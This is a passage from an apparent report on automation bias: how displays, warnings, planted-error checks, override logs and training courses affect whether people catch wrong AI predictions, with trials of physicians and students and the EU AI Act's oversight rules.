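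On average, participants abandoned 1.0 right answers to follow the system and corrected 0.6 wrong ones, so its advice made their decisions slightly worse. Those who found the system more transparent tended to trust its competence more and to hold it more responsible for the decision. Both attitudes were associated with abandoning more right answers. But when the researchers controlled for these attitudes, people who found the system more transparent abandoned fewer right answers, as designers hope explanations will help users do.

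The evidence that explanations caused over-reliance here is weak. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, but they could not assign trust or a sense of responsibility, and people may have rated the system as more transparent because they already trusted it. Seeing explanations correlated only weakly with abandoning right answers (0.105), and chance could easily produce that correlation in a group of 200. The tutoring experiment is better evidence, because each participant used every display and the written reasons themselves changed what people did.

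The 35 studies reviewed by Romeo and Conti, with 19,774 participants, also suggest that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias. In one study, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some of them with heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI system. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the system was right. When it was wrong, they encouraged over-diagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. However, the overall differences between groups were not significant. Making explanations shorter or longer does not simply solve this problem. Among 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, the simplest explanations were the most misleading when the advice was wrong, but in an experiment on hiring, complex explanations were harder to process.

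Romeo and Conti describe these results without combining them statistically, and they excluded conference papers, where much human–computer interaction research appears. Their review therefore supports the claim that explanations often fail, but does not reliably estimate how often.

### Separate verdicts from photographs and data

Displays can also prompt checking by showing where a system's assessments conflict. A used car may look well kept in photographs but have a mileage far too high for its price, and a single verdict hides this conflict. In their car-price experiment, Mishra and colleagues queried the language model GPT-5.1 three times about each listing, once with the photographs, once with the technical data and once with both. They then divided the 240 participants equally among four displays.

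| Display | Follow rate | Catch rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |
| Always following the overall verdict | 100% | 0% | 75% |

Participants had only two options, so the accuracy formula applies. For the fullest display, it gives 0.75 × 0.774 + 0.25 × 0.354 = 0.669. That is five percentage points higher than with the plainest display, because participants followed the verdicts more often, but eight points lower than if they had followed every verdict without looking at the car.

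On cars where the separate verdicts from the photographs and the data agreed, showing them raised the follow rate from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the catch rate from 37.5% to 25.0%. On cars where they disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. The researchers had made the overall verdict right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement was no reason to trust it more.

Participants may have treated the two verdicts as independent evidence, although both came from the same model. The Danish doctors who counted a dipstick result twice made a similar mistake. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, which would remove the false reassurance of seeing them agree. They have not tested this, and it would help only if people learned to treat a conflict as a warning.

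In a working system, conflicts between photographs and data may well predict errors, and users might notice this if they learn how their decisions turned out. Participants in this experiment received no such feedback. The catch rates also depend on very few cars, because the pool contained only eight wrong verdicts of each kind. The accuracy gain was 2.2 percentage points from separate verdicts, which was not statistically significant, and 2.9 points from explanations, which was barely significant.

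### The user's own answer first

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's prediction have something to compare it with. Romeo and Conti describe a direct test of whether this order matters, in which participants judged whether a defendant was guilty. Those who saw the AI assessment before forming their own view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. This supports the idea that people anchor on the first answer they see.

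Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answers. In a study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, those who saw the AI output first made more accurate diagnoses overall, but wrong output misled them more. Those who diagnosed first sometimes clung to a mistaken diagnosis, or became complacent about the system's later advice after it agreed with them.

The main drawback is the extra time. If a clinic bought a system so that doctors could spend two minutes on a scan instead of five, asking for a full diagnosis before showing the prediction removes most of the time saved. Doctors in a hurry may also enter the most common diagnosis just to reveal the prediction. The clinic could detect this by comparing the first answers with the final ones and checking how long the first answers took. It could also require a first answer only for serious decisions or a random sample of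 cases.

Shorter interruptions are less disruptive but may achieve less. Participants in the car experiment had to spend at least 20 seconds on every listing, yet they missed more than half of the wrong verdicts. Everyone had the same minimum, so it may still have helped a little. A ten-second pause also adds up to 50 minutes a day for someone who judges 300 cases, and she could spend it looking at her phone instead of checking the prediction.

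### Interventions that depend on the user's trust

Users may trust a system too much at some moments and too little at others, and the same interruption is unlikely to suit both. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested displays that changed with the user's trust. Lay people each answered 30 science questions, and medical doctors diagnosed 30 written cases. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI system's answer and confidence before giving a final answer. They then learned which answer was right and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

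Doctors' trust in the system predicted how they responded when it disagreed with them. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore showed some participants an argument for the system's answer when their trust was below 5, and showed others reasons why it might be wrong when their trust was above 8. The supporting arguments reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and the counter-arguments reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Final accuracy rose in both cases, so the reduction in one kind of error outweighed any increase in the other. Showing the arguments all the time worked less well, and constant supporting arguments made the doctors less accurate.

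A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help. This suggests that distrustful users needed something to evaluate, although each supporting argument came with a 15-second wait that may have helped too.

These percentages cover only cases in which the user's first answer differed from the system's, so they would be smaller across all decisions. The comparison at high or low trust is also less reliable than a fully randomised one, because a display can change how much people trust the system, so the people at high trust in one group may differ from those at high trust in another. Each group had only 20 or 30 participants.

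The method would be hard to use at work. Users would have to rate their trust after every case, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer it reliably from behaviour. The participants also learned the right answer immediately, which most users do not. Low trust may also be deserved. If a model has just failed on several patients from a new clinic, a supporting argument may persuade the doctor to accept its next wrong prediction.

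### Confidence scores

A confidence score can help users choose which predictions to check, as long as the score is calibrated. Suppose a system gives half its predictions a 95% chance of being right and the other half a 60% chance, and both figures are accurate. A user who followed every prediction would be right 77.5% of the time. If she is right 75% of the time on her own in both groups, she could follow the confident predictions, decide the other cases herself, and be right 85% of the time. But if she also finds the doubtful cases hard and gets only 60% of them right, this approach would be no more accurate than following every prediction.

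Mishra and colleagues note that several displays that helped people tell right advice from wrong indicated how reliable the advice was, for example by showing the chance that it was correct. This is harder to do with a chatbot because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, developers still struggle to compute reliable confidence for language models, compared with older predictive systems. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe displays that explain several possible answers when confidence is low and only the top one when it is high, so that users spend their reading time on the doubtful cases.

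A confidence percentage is quick to read, but people may stop reading it if it barely changes from case to case. A score that is too high is worse than a useless one, because it discourages checks where they are most needed.

### Warnings on doubtful cases

A general warning can make people check more. Romeo and Conti describe a hiring experiment with 93 people in which participants who knew that the AI system might make errors examined its recommendations more thoroughly. Emphasising participants' responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. A reminder such as "the final decision is yours" is easy to add, but this result gives little reason to expect it to help much.

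In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings that differed from case to case. They randomly assigned 72 physicians to two groups, and each physician worked through six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. All the physicians had training in AI, but in the team's earlier research such training had not protected doctors from wrong advice.

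One group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard set of test questions, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The rating and colour came from the average judgement of three language models from different families. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning against an expert rubric. The group that saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016).

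This is good evidence that the warnings improved reasoning in these six cases, though the true effect could be anywhere from very small to nearly twice the estimated 7.6 points. That estimate covers cases with and without errors, so it does not show whether physicians rejected more wrong recommendations, made better use of right ones, or both. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, because physicians saw both or neither. The paper is a preprint posted in June 2026.

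A red traffic light was probably a more reliable sign of error in the trial than it would be in a clinic. Suppose the light turns red for 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. When half the recommendations are wrong, 88% of red lights mark an error. If ChatGPT were right 95% of the time, 1,000 recommendations would produce 35 red lights on wrong answers and 95 on right ones, so only 27% would mark an error. Physicians who found nothing wrong behind most red lights might start dismissing them without checking.

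Even so, such a light could save many hours of checking. At five minutes a check, examining all 1,000 recommendations would take 83 hours, while examining only the 130 with a red light would take about 11 hours and cover 35 of the 50 errors. The other 15 errors would have a green or amber light, and physicians may become less likely to notice them, as the breast-screening readers were when the AI system marked nothing.

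### Second opinions from other models

The traffic light used colour to summarise a second opinion from other models. Its value depends on whether those models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they will agree on about 82 questions and be wrong on one of those. If they share half their errors, they will agree on 90 and be wrong on five. A user who accepts every answer the models agree on will then accept half of the first model's errors.

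People do not respond very selectively to disagreement. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues that Mishra and colleagues cite, a second opinion that disagreed with an AI system made people rely on the system less, even when it was right. In another experiment, people over-relied on panels of AI advisers when the advice was unanimous and hesitated when the advisers disagreed widely. Adding each model's reasons may not help, since one study found that this could increase over-reliance compared with a simple signal of disagreement.

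Querying a second model takes little staff time unless the models disagree and someone has to find out which is right. A second opinion is therefore most useful when the user has an independent way to settle the question. For example, a doctor can repeat a blood test to resolve a disagreement that would only confuse a patient at home.

### A silent trial before launch

Before staff use a system, an organisation can test it on its own cases in a silent trial. The software records a prediction for every case but does not show it to the staff, who decide as usual. The organisation later compares the predictions and decisions with the outcomes.

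In a silent trial, staff never see the system's predictions, so the predictions cannot influence the decisions used to judge them. A hospital can use the trial to collect the figures it needs to decide when doctors should defer to the system, including how often each is right and how many errors they share. It can also check whether the predictions arrive early enough to be useful. For example, a hospital could have counted how often the Epic sepsis model's score rose before anyone ordered antibiotics.

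For rare conditions, the trial has to be long. Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients have a disease and the system detects about 80% of them. To estimate the detection rate to within ten percentage points, the clinic would need about 3,000 patients, of whom about 60 would have the disease. At 50 patients a day, this would take 12 weeks.

If the system works, delaying its use can harm patients. If it would have helped doctors detect one more sick patient in ten, about six of the 60 sick patients would go undetected because of the trial. The hospital could reduce this harm by having a separate team review the most alarming predictions, although the team's interventions would affect some of the results. A silent trial also cannot show how often staff will follow right predictions or catch wrong ones, because they have not yet seen any predictions.

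### Planted errors

Once the system is in use, an organisation can plant wrong predictions among the real ones to measure how often users catch them. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A hospital could use old scans with known diagnoses, so that no patient's treatment depends on the answer. If it plants errors in current cases, the software must reveal each error and show the real prediction before anyone acts on the false one.

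Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 cases a month and the hospital adds 40 with planted errors. If she catches 16 of them, her estimated catch rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A colleague who catches 22 may just have been lucky, so one month's results are not enough to rank staff. After three months at the same rate, the margin falls to about nine points. At three minutes a case, the planted cases take each reviewer two hours a month.

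Planted errors may keep people checking by making errors less rare, but they can also make people too suspicious. If the system is wrong in ten of the 1,000 real cases, adding 40 planted errors raises the share of wrong predictions from 1% to almost 5%. A reviewer who gets used to that rate may reject more correct predictions, so the hospital should also monitor her follow rate.

The hospital should plant errors that the system has made before and that a careful reviewer could detect. If the errors are absurd, a high catch rate is little evidence that staff will catch subtler ones, and staff may learn to recognise the test. Some will resent being deceived. The resentment should be lower if the hospital tells staff in advance that it plants errors and uses the results to improve the work rather than to punish people, but the warning may make staff more alert than usual.

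No experiment described here tested planted errors, silent trials or override logs as workplace routines, and the size of any benefit to decisions is unknown. The argument for using them is that they give an organisation information it would otherwise lack.

### A log of overrides

An override log records the prediction, the user's decision, the reason for any override and the outcome. A company can use it to check whether overrides make decisions better or worse. In the car experiment, only about a third of overrides corrected an error. If a company found the same pattern in its log, it would know that its staff were rejecting too many predictions.

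A log of overrides is more useful if it includes the reasons for them. Suppose a bank's officers lent to 60 firms that its model predicted would default. In 20 cases they cited a recent fact, such as a new contract, and 14 of those firms repaid. In the other 40 they cited a general impression of the owner, and 12 repaid. The bank might keep allowing overrides based on recent facts and ask for a second opinion on the rest. It would learn little about overrides in which officers rejected firms that the model predicted would repay, since those firms would get no loan.

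A log that records only overrides also misses every wrong prediction that staff accepted. For Anna's 100 car listings, it would contain 16 overrides, half of them correct, but none of the 12 wrong predictions she followed. The organisation therefore needs to record outcomes for accepted predictions too, or at least for a random sample of them.

If staff must spend even half a minute filling in a form to override a prediction but can accept it with one click, accepting is easier, and the form encourages over-reliance. Asking for a reason on a random sample of acceptances would make the effort more equal. A menu of reasons is quicker to use than a blank box, but tired staff may pick whichever reason comes first. Changing the order of the menu from case to case would show how often this happens.

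## Training people to judge predictions critically

An override log may show that a loan officer accepts most of her model's errors, but she still has to learn to recognise them. Training courses try to build this skill by explaining how models fail, letting people experience a failure, giving them feedback on their own decisions, teaching them probability or having them practise without AI. Researchers have mostly tested these methods in short experiments, with very different results.

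### Knowledge of how models fail

The easiest training to provide is a short lesson on how AI systems work and where they go wrong. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, randomly assigned lay people to different short tutorials on machine learning, then had them make decisions with a model's help, including on cases unlike its training data. The tutorials helped some people rely on the model more appropriately, depending on the tutorial's form and the person's skill at the task.

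A lesson can also make people more suspicious without making them better judges. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some high-school students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They followed 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The text did not significantly reduce this rate, but it did lead students to ignore more of the correct ones.

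*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), which cites that experiment, reports that a different AI-literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. The two results are compatible because a student may get better at deciding when to ask a chatbot and still not notice when its answer is wrong.

A lesson about one particular model might help more than a general one. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested whether people could learn to anticipate which questions a language model would get wrong. Teaching them its failure patterns improved their guesses in 10 subjects and worsened them in 4. The paper argues that such lessons should be judged by the accuracy of these guesses rather than of people's final answers. A user who learns that a model is bad at tax law may not know enough tax law to correct it, and final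 accuracy would then make a successful lesson look useless. An employer needs both measures, because a user who expects an error still has to decide what to do.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest teaching people that a language model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it produced the answer. They also want developers to translate benchmark scores into plain summaries of what to expect, since few people know what 85% on a standard test means for their own questions. Such summaries could correct the common mistake of assuming that a model that does well on one task will do well on others that seem similar.

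### Experience of actual failures

Letting people experience an automated aid's failure seems to work better than warning them that it may fail, but the benefit is narrow. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnoses by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

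The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it worked perfectly for half of them and missed two of the ten faults for the others. In the test, the aid correctly handled nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training.

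The training did not reduce errors of commission. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, and the groups barely differed. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead. Students who experienced these errors checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed, so a course should include both missed problems and wrong suggestions.

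When the aid missed a second fault later in the test, only 22% of the students who had been warned but not trained overlooked it. They had learned about as much from the first miss as the others had from the training. In a hospital, though, a first miss like this could harm a patient.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested 88 students in a similar simulation where the aid's errors were wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them received one at the end. Of the students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis, 4.5% followed the final one, compared with 20.4% of the others. Whether the aid gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final error made no significant difference. All the students had practised finding faults by hand and passed a test of that skill, so they knew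 how to check the diagnoses.

Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Trainers who only check whether people open the evidence will miss it, so they should also ask people to write down what the evidence implies before deciding.

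In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is a fair summary of what warnings alone achieved, but it is too pessimistic if it means that training never helps. In the experiment with 88 students, an early failure cut commission errors by more than three-quarters. However, researchers tested the students in these experiments within hours of the failure, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted a month.

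Seeing failures can also put people off a useful system. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people watched an AI tool draw diagrams, with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of them. They could then pay to use the tool on further tasks, and those who had seen more errors offered less. That is sensible if the tool fails half the time, but if a trainer shows a failure in every second case for practice, trainees may leave with far too low an opinion of a tool that is right 95% of the time.

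*To Err Is AI!* (2024) reports an experiment with 234 people, some of whom looked for faults in an AI system as if they were debugging it. The researchers hoped this would teach them when to trust the system. Afterwards they relied on it less, but their reliance was no more appropriate.

### Feedback on one's own reliance

Users may also need to learn how often they miss errors. A doctor who thinks she catches most errors has little reason to change how she checks, even if she knows how models fail. In puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, participants who received both payment and immediate feedback rejected about twice as many wrong answers as the control group, though the payment may explain part of the difference.

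In *Knowing About Knowing*, Gadiraju (2023) and two co-authors tested a tutorial that showed people that an AI system's advice could be wrong. Among the 249 participants, those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the system too little. The tutorial had no clear effect overall. It improved reliance among those who had overestimated themselves, but may have worsened it among those who had underestimated themselves, perhaps because they rejected more of the system's good advice after learning that they were better than they had thought and the system was worse.

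Giving everyone the same lesson may therefore help some people and harm others. Users could learn which mistake they tend to make from their own follow rate and catch rate, but these rates are hard to measure from ordinary work. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases, 50 cases contain only about five errors, and a user who caught two of the five might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. A training exercise with 30 wrong predictions would narrow the margin of error to about 18 percentage points.

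### Forecasting and probability skills

The best long-running evidence for any training comes from forecasting. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers estimated the probability of events such as elections and wars, and the organisers scored these forecasts once the outcomes were known. At the start of each year, the organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour and taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates, watch for common biases and review their mistakes.

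*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than the untrained ones over the four years. If the untrained group had averaged 0.20, a 10% improvement would have lowered that to 0.18. The gain is modest, but it came from an hour's work and lasted through months of new questions, which happened in few of the other training experiments.

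The volunteers did not judge AI predictions, so the result does not show that the module reduces over-reliance. It might do so indirectly, because a manager who has estimated a 20% chance of a strike from past disputes has a reason to investigate further when a model gives 70%. The training might also help her give a good prediction the weight it deserves. However, the volunteers chose to forecast in their free time and received scores for it, and staff whose employer sends them on a course may be less motivated.

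### Practice without AI

Research on pilots offers some evidence about which skills need practice. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well by hand, even though most rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Judging an AI prediction relies on this kind of thinking.

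The study had no comparison group of pilots who practised regularly, so it suggests what to practise but not how much practice helps. The evidence that doctors lose skills is mixed, as the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies showed.

Practice can also harm patients if it takes place during real examinations. Suppose a clinic finds growths in 34% of examinations with AI and 22% without. If its doctors switch the AI off for one examination in ten, they will find growths in about 12 fewer patients per 1,000. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this, though doctors cannot move the camera in a recording.

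### Two trials with trained doctors

Most of these experiments tested students or volunteers with little at stake. Qazi, Ali and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences instead ran two trials with licensed physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed an AI course. The course took 20 hours and covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors did far better with a language model than without it, but in the trial on automation bias, the model's recommendations misled them.

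| | Access trial | Planted-error trial |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians in the results | 58 | 44 |
| Training | All trained | All trained |
| Comparison | Language model and conventional resources, against conventional resources alone | ChatGPT's recommendations with errors in three of six cases, against its unaltered recommendations |
| Average diagnostic reasoning scores | 71.4% against 42.6% | 73.3% against 84.9% |
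| Adjusted difference | +27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2) | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |

Neither trial had an untrained group, so neither measured the effect of the training. The 27.5 points are the benefit of having a language model, and the 14 points are the harm from errors in its recommendations, both for doctors who had taken the course. The course halved that harm if untrained doctors would have lost 28 points to the same errors, but it made no difference if they would also have lost 14.

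The American trial in which GPT-4 barely helped doctors, *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, can't provide the missing comparison, because its results could differ from those in Pakistan for several reasons besides the course. The American doctors without the model already scored 74%, while those in Pakistan scored 43% and had much more room to improve. The trials also used different versions of the model.

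The trained doctors still made both kinds of mistake. In the access trial, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they probably rejected or failed to seek some of its good advice. But LUMS, the researchers' university, said in a statement that doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi attributes this to warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seemed to have missed.

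In the planted-error trial, the harm per wrong recommendation was larger than the headline figure because only half the cases contained an error. If the other cases were unaffected, scores on the flawed cases fell by about 28 points on average. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial's LUMS registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but recognisable to trained doctors.

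Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a human adviser would have had the same effect. Doctors might have followed the same wrong diagnoses just as often if a respected colleague had suggested them, and nobody would have called it automation bias. The experiment in which wrong advice did similar harm whether it was labeled as AI or human supports this objection. The trial therefore shows that bad advice misleads trained doctors, but not that they trust a machine more than a person.

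The errors are just as harmful to patients if the objection is right, but it affects what a course should teach. If doctors tend to accept wrong advice from any source, lessons on neural networks will not solve the problem. Practice in testing any suggestion against the patient's symptoms might help more, and would also help them catch a colleague's mistakes.

To measure the effect of the training, a trial would need four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each receiving either sound or flawed recommendations. The team's 2026 traffic-light trial did not measure this effect either, because all 72 of its physicians had training in AI.

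### Medical students

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues piloted a shorter exercise with 185 second-year medical students (*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 2026). After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, which leaves 94 with no change.

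The weakest students gained the most, but some might have improved simply by thinking about the case again, and the pilot had no group that did so without AI. When students rated how much the chatbot had influenced them, both those it had helped and those it had harmed reported more influence than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that it had changed their answers, but apparently not whether it had improved them. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such exercises with a teacher-led discussion.

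*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a 2025 review by Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes how a supervisor can discuss a case with a trainee who used AI on it. The supervisor asks for the trainee's own diagnosis and reasoning, then for the evidence behind the AI output and how the trainee checked it. The supervisor then gives feedback, fills gaps in the trainee's knowledge and recommends how to use AI next time. The review also distinguishes doctors who divide the work with AI from those who use it at every step, and advises matching the approach to the task and its risk. These are sensible proposals from experienced teachers, but the review is not a trial and does not show that trainees taught this way catch more errors.

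### A sample course

A bank could combine these methods in the course below, which gives officers who judge personal loans six weekly sessions of about two hours each. All the exercises use real applications from before the bank bought its model, so the trainers know which borrowers repaid. The developers must not have trained the model on these loans, or its predictions will be more accurate in the exercises than at work.

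| Session | Exercise | Predictions shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judging alone | Give a probability of repayment for 40 applications, then compare it with the outcomes | None |
| 2. How this model fails | Guess which of 40 predictions are wrong | 30 right, 10 wrong |
| 3. Experiencing failures | Decide 30 applications and write down the most important fact in each | 18 right, 12 wrong, with five suspicious documents that the software fails to flag |
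| 4. Weighing the evidence | Work slowly through 10 applications and explain each override | 5 right, 5 wrong |
| 5. One's own record | Decide 60 applications alone, then again with the prediction | 30 right, 30 wrong |
| 6. Ordinary work | Decide 40 applications at normal speed, then 15 with the system switched off | 36 right, 4 wrong, then none |

The first session borrows from the Good Judgment Project. The trainer gives the officers the base rate of repayment and has them compare their own estimates with the outcomes. If an officer gave each of ten borrowers a 90% chance of repaying and only six repaid, she has evidence that she is overconfident before the trainer introduces the model.

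In the second session, officers learn what the model predicts, what data it uses and which borrowers it misjudges most often. They practise on fresh examples. The lessons on language-model errors had mixed results, and a course that simply listed this model's weaknesses might too, so the trainer should check whether the officers' guesses improve.

In the third session, officers get no hint about which applications contain errors. Suppose the model predicts that a man will repay because he has a steady salary, but his file contains a letter about his employer's upcoming closure. The trainer should discuss how to weigh evidence with an officer who writes down "employer closing" but still follows the prediction, and how to read the file with one who never mentions the letter. The session includes unflagged documents because practice with wrong predictions may not teach people to look for problems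 when the software finds none.

The fourth session teaches the eight-step weighing procedure. Some of the applications officers review in this session should contain a fact the model has already used, such as a missed credit-card payment, to test whether they count it twice. In the fifth session, each officer receives her own follow rate and catch rate and discusses a few of her mistakes with the trainer. An officer who catches most errors but rejects half the right predictions needs different advice from one who accepts everything.

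These exercises contain far more errors than real work, which gives officers more practice but also teaches them to override the model too readily. A sign that justifies an override when half the predictions are wrong may be far too weak when the model is right 90% of the time. The trainer should tell officers at the end of each exercise how many predictions were wrong, and the last session uses the model's normal error rate. Only four of that session's 40 predictions are wrong, so officers who reject ten will see that they overturned at least six correct ones.

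The course takes 12 hours per officer, or 600 hours for a bank with 50 officers. It also gives them no practice with the kinds of applicants the bank has always refused, because nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid.

### How to evaluate the course

The bank should randomly choose half the officers to take the course now and half to take it later. Until then, the second group serves as a control, and could attend an ordinary lending course of the same length so that extra attention does not explain any difference between the groups. Without a control group, the bank might credit the course with an improvement caused by experience with the model or a change in the economy.

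Both groups then take the same test, and the bank scores the follow rate and catch rate separately. A course might change how often officers follow the model without improving their judgement, as the displays Mishra and colleagues tested did with car prices. The invented results below show how a single accuracy figure can mislead the bank.

| | Follow rate | Catch rate | Accuracy if half the predictions are wrong | Accuracy if a tenth are wrong |
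|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 90% | 40% | 65% | 85% |
| After the course | 80% | 60% | 70% | 78% |

On a test in which half the predictions are wrong, the course seems to have worked. At work, where a tenth are wrong, the same officers would be seven points less accurate, because in every 100 cases they would reject two more wrong predictions but also nine more right ones. They do tell right predictions from wrong ones slightly better, since the percentage of right predictions they accept and the percentage of wrong ones they reject add up to 140 instead of 130. But the course would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong prediction cost the bank more than four and a half times as much as rejecting a right one.

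The test needs enough people as well as enough wrong predictions. Suppose each officer sees 20 wrong predictions and the officers' true catch rates typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points. With 50 officers in each group, the bank would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 50%. A bank with 50 officers in total could detect only a much larger improvement and might do better to run a joint trial with other banks.

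A questionnaire about AI cannot replace this test. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model being trained scored 55.2 on an AI-literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. They rated themselves higher on understanding data and AI concepts, but not significantly higher on recognising or resisting attempts by AI to influence them.

The bank should repeat the test three to six months later with new tasks, such as a different kind of loan or an updated model with different faults. Officers who did well on the first test only because they had memorised the old model's weaknesses will do badly on this one. The follow-up should also include some applications without any prediction, preferably at the start of the day. After a day with the system, the results may partly reflect tiredness or short-term dependence. This may also have happened in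 *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, where participants judged news straight after using a chatbot.

### What EU law requires

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, makes some of this training a legal matter. In its original form, it required companies that develop or use AI systems to take measures, as best they could, to give their staff sufficient AI literacy, meaning enough skill and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. The level required depended on people's existing knowledge and how they used the system. The article did not prescribe a course or a test.

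The EU amended the Act, including Article 4, in 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed lifting the duty from companies and having the Commission and member states encourage AI literacy instead. Guides from 2025 describe the old duty, so employers should check the amended wording.

Two other articles bear more directly on over-reliance, but they cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include software that scores individuals' creditworthiness, but not a tool that estimates the price of a used car. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which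 the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need.

According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, including these duties, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

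Critics argue that rules requiring people to oversee algorithms assume abilities people do not have. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies from around the world and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. He warns that these policies can make a faulty algorithm seem safe and shift the blame for its errors to the employee who was supposed to catch them. Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that its staff can oversee it effectively.

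The experiments support this criticism where the law relies on awareness. In the spacecraft simulation, everyone knew that the aid could fail, but 80% of those with only that knowledge missed the first fault it overlooked. The criticism is weaker against Article 26, which requires competence, authority and support as well as awareness. A bank that gave its officers 90 seconds per application, for example, would struggle to show that it had supported them. But Article 26 does not specify how to measure competence, and a bank might accept a certificate of attendance as proof. The follow and catch rates from the bank's own tests would be better evidence that its officers can do what the law requires.
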